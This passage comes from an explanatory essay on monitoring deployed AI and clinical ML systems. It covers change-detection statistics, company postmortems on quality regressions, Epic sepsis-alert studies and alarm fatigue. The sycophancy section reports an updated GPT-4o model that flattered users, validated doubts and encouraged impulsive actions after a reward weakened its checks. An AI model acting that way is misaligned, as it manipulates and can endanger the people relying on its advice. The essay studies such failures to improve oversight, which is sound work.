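Both times are counted in outputs. Chronopoulou and Fellouris (2011) derive these expressions in *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* for quantities that vary continuously, so the expressions are approximations for separate outputs. The full expression for the delay adds e^−h to h − 1, which matters only when h is small. The figures below include this term.

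Suppose the support assistant's owner accepts one false alarm every 500 days, or every million answers. For a rise from 4% to 4.5%, K is 0.00031 and the first equation gives an h of 5.77. The average delay is then 4.77 / 0.00031, or about 15,200 answers.

| New share of low-scoring answers | K per answer | h | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2% | 0.00005 | 4.0 | 30 days |
| 4.5% | 0.00031 | 5.8 | 8 days |
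| 5% | 0.0012 | 7.1 | 2.5 days |
| 6% | 0.0045 | 8.4 | 20 hours |
| 8% | 0.016 | 9.7 | 6 hours |

Because h grows with the logarithm of the run length, making false alarms ten times rarer delays the alert only slightly when the change is large. It adds less than two hours for a rise to 8%, but more than three and a half days for a rise to 4.5%.

Measuring more often shortens the delay before an alert. Xie and colleagues simulate an average that rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a plot of the data. Their CUSUM detects the rise after 60 observations, which would take two months at one observation a day or one second at 60 a second. If the observations are labels that arrive late, that wait adds to the delay.

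Real detectors can be far slower than the minimum. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studied detectors that follow a language model's answer token by token and are meant to raise an alarm when the model starts to invent things. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. Of the 2,700 answers in the test set, 943 contained invented passages. The fastest detector, a neural network that works like a CUSUM with learned scores, took 11 to 13 tokens when it caught the start of an invented passage, and a simple linear detector took 31. But every detector missed more than two thirds of these starts, and counting the misses raised the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

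Invented passages lasted about 11 tokens on average, so many of them ended before the alarm. The answers were about 120 tokens long, so one false alarm per 100 tokens means roughly one per answer. Itkin attributes most of the gap between the actual delay and the estimated minimum of 1.3 tokens to the learned score, which used less than a quarter of the information in the 33 signals available for each token. The estimate of that information treats the signals as independent. If they overlap, it may count the same evidence more than once, and the true minimum would then be longer.

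### How a small group disappears in an average

Suppose an update to the assistant goes wrong for 0.8% of its traffic, or 16 answers a day. In this group, the share of answers below the confidence limit jumps from 4% to 30%. The share for the whole assistant becomes

0.992 × 4% + 0.008 × 30% ≈ 4.2%

A CUSUM of the overall share, set to give one false alarm every 500 days, takes about 28 days on average to give an alert. By then the affected customers have received about 450 answers. A separate CUSUM for these customers, who receive 16 answers a day, needs only about 18 answers, or just over one day, with the same time between false alarms.

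| Share of answers affected | Overall share below the limit | Delay, overall share | Delay, affected group alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 4.07% | 116 days | 3 days |
| 0.8% | 4.21% | 28 days | 1 day |
| 3% | 4.78% | 4 days | 9 hours |
| 16% | 8.16% | 6 hours | 2 hours |

The separate chart receives fewer answers, but each gives a much clearer signal. In the second row, an answer from the affected group carries about 7,000 times as much information as an average answer from the whole stream. Each chart in the table is tuned to the exact change, so a real chart would usually take longer to raise an alert.

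A company with far more traffic can detect smaller changes, but harmless day-to-day variation still limits detection. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a CUSUM of daily values takes about ten days to detect a fault that adds 0.2 points, even with millions of answers a day.

Experiments show the same weakness in commonly used drift detectors. *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) describes a data generator that adds noise to a group of any chosen size. The detectors missed many changes unless the group made up a large part of the data, so they could fail to detect that a model had begun to serve a minority badly.

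### What it costs to monitor many groups

The company does not know in advance which 0.8% of its traffic will fail, so it could divide all its traffic into 125 groups of 16 answers a day and give each group a CUSUM. If each chart gave a false alarm every 500 days, the 125 charts together would give one every four days. To return to one every 500 days overall, each chart would need an average run length of 62,500 days.

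That adds less than a day to the delay. The threshold h rises from 8.0 to 12.9, and the chart for the affected group needs about 31 answers instead of 18, or about two days instead of one. The extra delay is roughly ln(125) / K. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) gives a matching result for continuous measurements. When false alarms are very rare, running N CUSUMs together takes at most ln(N) / K longer than the best possible method.

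When a fault affects several groups at once, the Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps its advantage over a Bonferroni correction, as *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) shows for charts that run continuously. The company could also add up the evidence from all the charts. According to *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams* (2016), this works well only when a change affects many streams, and an alert based on the highest single chart works better when the change affects one or a few.

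Choosing the groups is harder than correcting for their number. A fault might follow the customer's language, the topic, the version of the app or the server that handled the request. Three such features with ten categories each give 1,000 combinations, which average two answers a day each. If a fault affected only one combination, its chart would take about 15 days to give an alert. The baseline would also be poor, because 30 normal days would provide only 60 answers per combination, of which two or three would score below the limit.

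*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests a test that does not need groups chosen in advance. The test compares the joint distribution of cases and prediction errors in two periods, so it can detect a decline among one kind of patient even if average performance stays the same. An alert would be followed by a search for the group, above some minimum size, in which performance had changed most. The paper lists this search and the detection of gradual drift among the open problems.

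### How a moving baseline absorbs slow change

An adaptive baseline hides slow drift because it moves with the data, and replacing Shewhart's chart with a CUSUM does not solve the problem. Suppose the share of low-scoring answers rises by 0.002 points a day, or 0.73 points a year. The share is then always about 0.03 points above the average of the previous 30 days. A CUSUM tuned to a gap of that size would give an alert about every 215 days, compared with every 500 days when nothing had changed, so staff could hardly tell drift from no change. Chance variation in the baseline would make this harder still. Against a static baseline from a year earlier, the gap would be the full 0.73 points, and a sudden change of that size takes about four days to detect.

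Comparing each model release only with the one before has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors more and more over several releases. OpenAI first measured this in November 2025, after users complained about the model's overfamiliar tone and a safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

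After a larger rise in mentions of "goblin" with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions. The word was therefore about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it. If the other responses had the normal rate, the overall rate would have only tripled.

When OpenAI trained the Nerdy personality, one reward favoured words for creatures such as goblins, and the habit of using them spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and showed the habit too. This habit was mostly harmless, but more harmful ones could build up in the same way if nobody measures them or compares a new release with much older ones.

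### A fault in 0.8% of requests

In August 2025, a real fault at first affected the same small share of traffic as the assistant's faulty update. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a period when users complained that the quality of the company's Claude models had fallen. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic sent more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began.

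Two other faults overlapped with it. From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally made the models put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions or make obvious mistakes in code. A third fault, in the software that selects each token, sometimes dropped the most probable token. This fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

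Users noticed the decline first. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic could not easily tell their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Negative reports spiked on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect the spike with that day's traffic change.

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. The company concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Testing the model on correctly configured servers also cannot reveal that some customers' requests are going to the wrong servers. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made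 the faults harder to reproduce.

The average over all requests also did not show how unevenly the routing error affected people. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once that happened, their later messages were likely to go there too. Counting users who got several poor answers in a row might have revealed the problem sooner. That count would need its own baseline, because such runs also occur by chance.

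That autumn, OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, had faults that were spread even more thinly. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report, describes how user complaints grew after a new model launched in September, while top-line product metrics and the team's own use gave no immediate sign of a decline. The investigation found several small problems rather than one large one. A bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of an answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and quality fell when the tool had to summarise a long conversation several times to make room for more.

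To find such problems, the team used predictive models to look for links between hourly user retention and details such as software version, time of day, server cluster and hardware. The results gave some support to the separate tests that had pointed to the older hardware. With this method, a team can look for affected groups without setting up a chart for each one, but retention falls only after users have become unhappy enough to leave.

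### Why a three-point drop is hard to see

Claude Code users had new complaints in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
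- On 16 April, it told the models to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool initially reproduced the problems. Code reviews and automated tests missed the second fault, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers looking for it.

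Better detection would not have prevented the first of the three product changes behind the complaints about Claude Code's quality. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower performance at medium effort, and the company accepted this in return for faster answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* is therefore not quite right in stating that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three.

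The length limit is the clearest case of a noisy metric. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

If this means three percentage points, a standard calculation gives the number of test cases required. Suppose each version of a model answers a separate random sample of questions. For an accuracy p and a drop of d, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop needs about

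cases per version = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

An 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop from 70% accuracy, at a two-sided 5% significance level, requires about 3,700 cases per version (2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 7.84 / 0.03²). With 500 cases per version, the chance is only 18%, so a smaller evaluation that shows no significant decline is weak evidence that quality has stayed the same.

Detecting a difference between two versions takes far fewer cases when both answer the same questions. Most questions are easy or hard for both versions, so only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence of a difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) reports that, in typical comparisons of language models, ignoring this overlap makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is. Accounting for the overlap reduces the required sample by the square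 of 2.2, or a factor of about five.

Suppose the old version was right and the new one is wrong on 5.7% of questions, and the reverse is true on 2.7%. Accuracy has dropped three points, and the results have changed on 8.4% of questions. About 0.084 × 7.84 / 0.03², or 730 questions, would be enough to detect the drop. *When LLMs get significantly worse* also tests a way to cut a large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the questions whose results change. These savings apply to planned tests, where both versions answer the same questions. In ordinary traffic, usually only one version answers each request, so comparing live results before and after an update requires the larger number.

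Running many evaluations also makes a false alarm more likely. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop, but Anthropic does not give the evaluation's size or the uncertainty of the result.

How a model works can reveal more than its final score. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a task first towards editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The post-mortem does not confirm every detail of the audit, but the symptoms fit the three changes well. A company could monitor such behaviour continuously without waiting for anyone to mark the results.

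### A behaviour that nobody measured

In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model passed its tests despite a serious fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which can be dangerous when people ask for advice about their mental health.

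OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its evaluations before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

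A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, which sycophancy can improve. An alert for low values cannot detect a fault that raises the metric, however many outputs the alert covers. An alert for unusually high approval might have prompted someone to read the answers, but staff could easily have mistaken the high approval for success.

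OpenAI's one warning came from expert testers, some of whom said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI went with the positive results from users over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

Detection after the release was fast by comparison. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and monitored early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began returning to the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A fault that affects most users of a very popular product produces complaints faster than one that affects 0.8% of requests.

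### How often people notice first

Companies choose which incidents to describe in public, so these accounts can't show how often monitoring fails. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence from Microsoft's internal records. It compares hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, from June 2020 to February 2024, with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services.

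| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents reported by people | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents reported by monitors | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The generative AI services had proportionally more false alarms, and engineers or customers had to report a much larger share of their incidents. Making the existing monitors more sensitive would probably have caught more incidents but also caused more false alarms. The monitors varied little, which suggests that many kinds of failure had no suitable one. Chen and colleagues found that many had been adapted from monitors for other cloud services. In their example, a monitor opens an incident if more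 than 4% of calls fail within an hour, which would not detect an answer that arrives on time but is wrong.

Of the severe incidents they classified by hand, 14.5% involved invalid output, either low-quality responses (10.7%) or faulty content filters (3.8%). Users often reported these problems. The rest were poor performance (49.8%), which includes slow or unavailable services, and failed deployments (35.7%). Therefore, even for generative AI, most recorded severe incidents were of kinds that ordinary software monitoring can detect.

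That may be partly because an incident enters the database only after a monitor or a person has noticed it, so wrong answers that nobody reported are missing. The 38.3% covers every type of incident, so it is only a rough measure of how well monitors detect wrong answers. Almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and the data end in February 2024. Monitoring may have improved since then, although users still noticed some problems first in the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

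### Four causes and the companies' remedies

The published incidents have four main causes, and some incidents have more than one.

| Cause | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| No metric for the problem | GPT-4o's sycophancy; the creature metaphors; foreign characters in Claude's answers |
| A diluted metric | The routing error in its first weeks; the Codex language bug |
| A noisy metric | Anthropic's evaluations in August 2025; the length limit of April 2026 |
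| A signal ignored or not understood | GPT-4o testers' unease; the spike in complaints about Claude on 29 August 2025 |

Each cause needs a different remedy. More data or a better test will not make up for a missing metric, which has to be created. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and improve its other evaluations and user trials. It also planned to let some users opt in to testing new models before release. After the foreign-character fault, Anthropic added checks for unexpected characters when it deploys software. OpenAI gained new tools for auditing model behaviour from the goblin investigation.

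To counter dilution, Anthropic promised in 2025 to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where they could catch routing errors. OpenAI's Codex team ran extra evaluations on different combinations of server clusters and hardware, and removed the hardware that performed worse. It also had all OpenAI employees use the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 software switches that could make one user's version differ from another's.

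To address noisy metrics, Anthropic said in 2025 that it had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones. In 2026 it added a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, with separate results for each model. It also promised to have more of its staff use the public version, to improve its automated code review, and to phase in changes more gradually, with a waiting period, when they might reduce quality.

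OpenAI responded to the ignored signal by changing how it decides whether to release an update. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. A tester's mistaken impression will sometimes delay a good update, so the company is accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed problems.

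None of the companies has published figures on how well these measures work, and later events give reasons for caution. About six months after Anthropic announced more sensitive evaluations, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The new faults were in Claude Code rather than the servers, so the earlier remedies may have worked for the problems they were meant to catch. OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy did not help it find the goblins either, because a test for one unwanted habit rarely detects another.

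User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, and both companies have made them easier to submit and investigate. The Codex team redesigned its feedback command so that engineers can trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. But complaint rates vary by chance, which is why Anthropic twice had trouble recognising early reports as a sign of real faults. A CUSUM of complaints per thousand sessions, with separate charts for each server type and software version, would suit this problem. Someone would still need to check the complaints, because news coverage of a suspected decline can increase them even when the model has not changed.

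## What people and systems do when an alert fires

Hospitals have some of the best evidence on what happens after an alert fires, because their records show when each alert appeared, when staff began treatment and which patients fell ill. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, part of the medical-records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals across the United States.

### One limit in two groups of patients

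Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert to staff. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by University of Michigan researchers, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations with an alert limit of 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) used the same limit for 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston.

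| | Michigan, hospitalised patients | Houston, emergency visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share with sepsis | 7% | 3.7% |
| Share with an alert | 18% | 4.9% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 41% |
| Alert precision | 12% | 31% |
| Share of patients without sepsis who had an alert | 17% | 3.5% |

The limit flagged almost four times as large a share of patients in Michigan as in Houston. Hospitalised patients are usually sicker, and a longer stay gives their scores more chances to cross the limit. One hospital that Aquino described in 2019 used a limit of 6 in its emergency department and 8 on its wards. The right limit can also change over time. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, alerts jumped across 24 hospitals even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

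Houston's figures are better partly because of how the researchers counted. They covered the whole hospital stay and included alerts that came after sepsis had begun, which made up half of the 2,253 correct alerts. The Michigan researchers left out such late alerts and defined sepsis differently. In Houston, sepsis followed within six hours of only 550 alerts, a precision of 7.6%. Ostermayer and colleagues put the sensitivity for this window at 14.7%, but their calculation omits 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alert came at some other time. Including them lowers the sensitivity to 10%.

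### Alerts that arrive after the doctors have acted

In Houston, the median time between the alert and the onset of sepsis was zero minutes. A doctor who has already ordered antibiotics learns nothing from an alert that the patient may have sepsis.

The model can also look accurate because it has access to doctors' decisions. Its inputs include medication and laboratory data, so an order for a blood culture or antibiotics may raise the score. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults in which the model's AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay but 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have helped most, the AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

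In the 2021 Michigan study, 843 patients with sepsis had an alert, but all except 183 of them received timely antibiotics anyway. Only one alert in 38 was for a patient with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have treated late.

In its statement in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic defended the model by saying that doctors might have missed the same 183 patients. The company also said that a limit of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. If each check takes ten minutes, finding one of the 183 takes a little over six hours of staff time, which could be worthwhile for a deadly illness. But this assumes that staff keep checking carefully when seven alerts in eight are false. A higher limit would reduce false alarms, but the model, which already missed 67% of sepsis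 cases, would then miss more.

The dispute is partly about definitions. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 in Michigan. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, so it trained the model to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised.

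### Counting patients or counting alerts

Because scores update every 15 minutes, one patient can cross the limit many times. Singh calculates that if staff respond only to a patient's first alert, they must evaluate eight people to find one case of sepsis, which matches the precision of 12%. (Healthcare Innovation gives 15 for this policy, which does not fit the study's counts.) If staff reassess the patient at every crossing and look for sepsis in the next four hours, they need 109 evaluations per case.

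In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, with an alert limit of 25. There were six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they counted each prediction separately. The AUC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. The count per patient leaves out most of the repeated false alarms that a nurse would see.

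After an alert fires, many hospitals silence further alerts about that patient for some hours. In Tuttle and colleagues' analysis, an eight-hour silence lowered the AUC of sepsis alerts from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later alert that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital could reduce this risk by ending the silence if the patient's score rises much further.

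### What the second version improved

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own past patients. The researchers found the limit at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

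| Health system | Limit for 60% sensitivity | AUC | Alert precision | Median warning before sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy on scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But hospitals could not copy each other's limits, because at Emory's limit of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The figures also exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so a sensitivity of 60% among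 the rest amounts to about 42% of all cases.

Most alerts were still false. Silencing alerts for eight hours greatly reduced their number but not the share that were false. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a similar precision of 11.4% in another group of hospitals, with a limit of 9 that caught 82% of cases. When they used only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, which is commonly done when sepsis is suspected, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The new version may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

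These studies measure prediction, not patient outcomes. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic points to a study at MetroHealth, where the hospital validated the model before trying it in live care. In that randomised trial, pharmacists as well as emergency clinicians saw the alerts, and patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner. The result depends on how the alerts were used, including who saw them and what they could do in response.

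### How false alarms change people's responses

Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984) described how false alarms weaken people's response to later warnings. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about nine in ten participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms.

This habit, called probability matching, can make a sensitive alert almost useless. If staff can't tell true alerts from false ones, then

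share of problems acted on = sensitivity × share of alerts acted on

In the first Michigan study, the software had a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. If staff matched their response rate to that precision, they would act on 0.33 × 0.12, or about 4%, of sepsis cases. If a higher limit lowered sensitivity to 25% but raised precision to 20%, they would act on 5% of cases, although the software caught fewer. Doctors also look at the patient, so they should do better than this. But a hospital still can't choose a limit from the model's accuracy alone, because the limit also affects how often staff respond to alerts.

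*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes another sepsis alert, developed after an earlier process produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The designers chose a limit intended to avoid alert fatigue and accepted a sensitivity of 76% instead of their target of 80%.

Later experiments do not all show a smooth relationship between the precision of warnings and how people respond to them. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), volunteers watched road scenes for hazards. Sound warnings sped up detection by about 400 milliseconds, even though some hazards came without a warning. When a second experiment added false alarms, the benefit disappeared, and participants ignored the warnings in both the more reliable and the less reliable condition. Some earlier driving studies found that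 people comply more with reliable warnings, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. False alarms seem to reduce the benefit of warnings more than missed warnings do here, but there is no single precision at which people stop heeding warnings.

The number of prompts a person has already seen also matters. Claude Code asks users to approve commands before it runs them, and users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a test with dangerous commands, in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the software vendor Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%, and its rate did not fall over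 time. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this comparison, since it was replacing manual approval with the classifier, but the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

In one survey covered by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. This figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how many alarms nurses miss.

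Better information can help people recognise a false alarm. Computer-security analysts especially need this help because intrusion detectors often have false-alarm rates above 95% (*Cry Wolf*, 2020). In *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants judged intrusion alerts with and without a tool that pointed out the relevant features of the network traffic. With the tool, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. The share of participants who recognised the false alarm rose from zero to 53.8%. The percentages imply only 13 participants and four alerts each, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A version of the tool that gave help in several rounds did not improve accuracy, although participants always used it last and may have been tired.

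### Severity, ownership and persistence

Each alert should go to a particular person, with instructions on what to do and how soon. Engineers usually separate pages, which interrupt someone at any hour, from tickets, which wait for working hours. If the support assistant starts to reveal customers' addresses, an engineer should get a page. A slow rise in low-scoring answers needs only a ticket, assigned to a named person who must close it or explain why it can wait.

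The designer should also convert a false-alarm rate into the number of alarms a person will receive. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for software that listens for road hazards the driver can't see. False-positive rates of 1%, 2% and 5% per short window of sound produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of safe driving. The recording contained only about six minutes of safe driving, so the 58 comes from six alarms. But even far fewer alarms per hour would be unbearable in a car, although a 1% rate sounds strict.

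Alerting only when a problem persists prevents many brief false alarms. With a band of two SDs, the assistant's chart gives a false alarm about every 22 days. If the company waits for two days in a row outside the band, false alarms come about every 500 days, assuming the days are independent. This rule detects a rise from 4% to 4.9% after six days on average, about as fast as a rule that alerts after one day outside three SDs. It detects severe faults more slowly than the one-day rule because it always waits for a second day. A company can avoid this delay by adding an immediate alert for very large changes.

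### Alerts based on an error budget

Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) combines severity and persistence in one method. It begins with a target, such as 99.9% successful requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the number of failures that the service can have and still meet its target. The burn rate measures how fast the service is using it up:

burn rate = observed error rate / error rate that the target allows

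At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 10, it lasts three. To find the burn rate for an alert, the operator decides what share of the budget may go within a certain time. Thirty days have 720 hours, so using 2% of the budget in one hour means a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4. The workbook recommends three alerts as a starting point:

| Budget used | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Error rate for a 99.9% target | Response |
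| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | Ticket |

The software sends an alert only when the error rate exceeds the limit in both a long and a short time window. The long window shows that the problem has used a meaningful part of the error budget, and the short one shows that it is still happening. Suppose every request fails for ten minutes. The average over the past hour reaches the 1.44% limit after 52 seconds, and the on-call engineer gets a page. After the repair, that average stays above the limit for almost another hour. The five-minute average drops below it within five minutes, so the alert ends and the engineer knows that the repair worked.

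These numbers suit a service that rarely fails. Suppose the owner of the support assistant promises that at most 5% of answers will be wrong. A burn rate of 14.4 then means an error rate of 72%, and a burn rate of 6 means 30%, so neither page would be sent until the assistant was failing badly. The assistant also gives only about seven answers in five minutes. The ticket is more useful. If the error rate is normally 4% and rises to 10%, the three-day average passes 5% after about 12 hours, provided that someone marks the answers at once. The company could use the fast alerts for failures that software can recognise immediately, such as empty answers, and the slow one for quality.

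### Two years of monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes what it takes to keep such a system running. The paper's model, Control Tower, predicts which patients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals need palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and stress of serious illness. It uses 126 features and runs about 80,000 times a day.

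Four members of the team took monthly turns to check a dashboard every Monday and Thursday, which usually took 5 to 10 minutes. The developer of the model was not among them, because that person had to be free to retrain it. What the team found determined which of four messages went to clinical staff:

- Blue meant that everything was working normally.
- Green announced a minor change, such as a new screen layout.
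- Yellow warned of possibly worse performance, for example because scores were a day old, and left the use of the tool to the staff's judgement.
- Red told staff not to use the tool until the team had repaired it, for example because one of its inputs was missing completely.

Most faults were unrelated to statistical drift. Databases became unavailable during nightly updates, a security certificate needed updating, and a server restarted without warning. Blood tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, seemed to become rarer, but the patients had not changed. The laboratory had adopted a new code that the model did not recognise. The team linked the new code to the old feature and did not have to retrain the model.

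The team never built the planned system for collecting outcomes, because other work took priority. It instead watched the distribution of predictions and inputs, which cannot reveal every loss of accuracy. Faust and colleagues give the example of a 5% shift in a feature, which one team member might ignore and another treat as urgent. The team settled such disagreements by email, because setting a fixed limit for every feature seemed impractical. The dashboard marked a feature red if a test found drift at the 5% significance level. With 126 features, about six would be red by chance if nothing had changed, so someone had to judge which ones mattered.

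Staffing affected the response as much as the dashboard did. During the pandemic, the hospital put some technical staff on leave, and repairs that normally took less than a day took up to a week. The team was planning automatic emails for large shifts and expected to keep checking manually, though less often.

### When software acts without waiting

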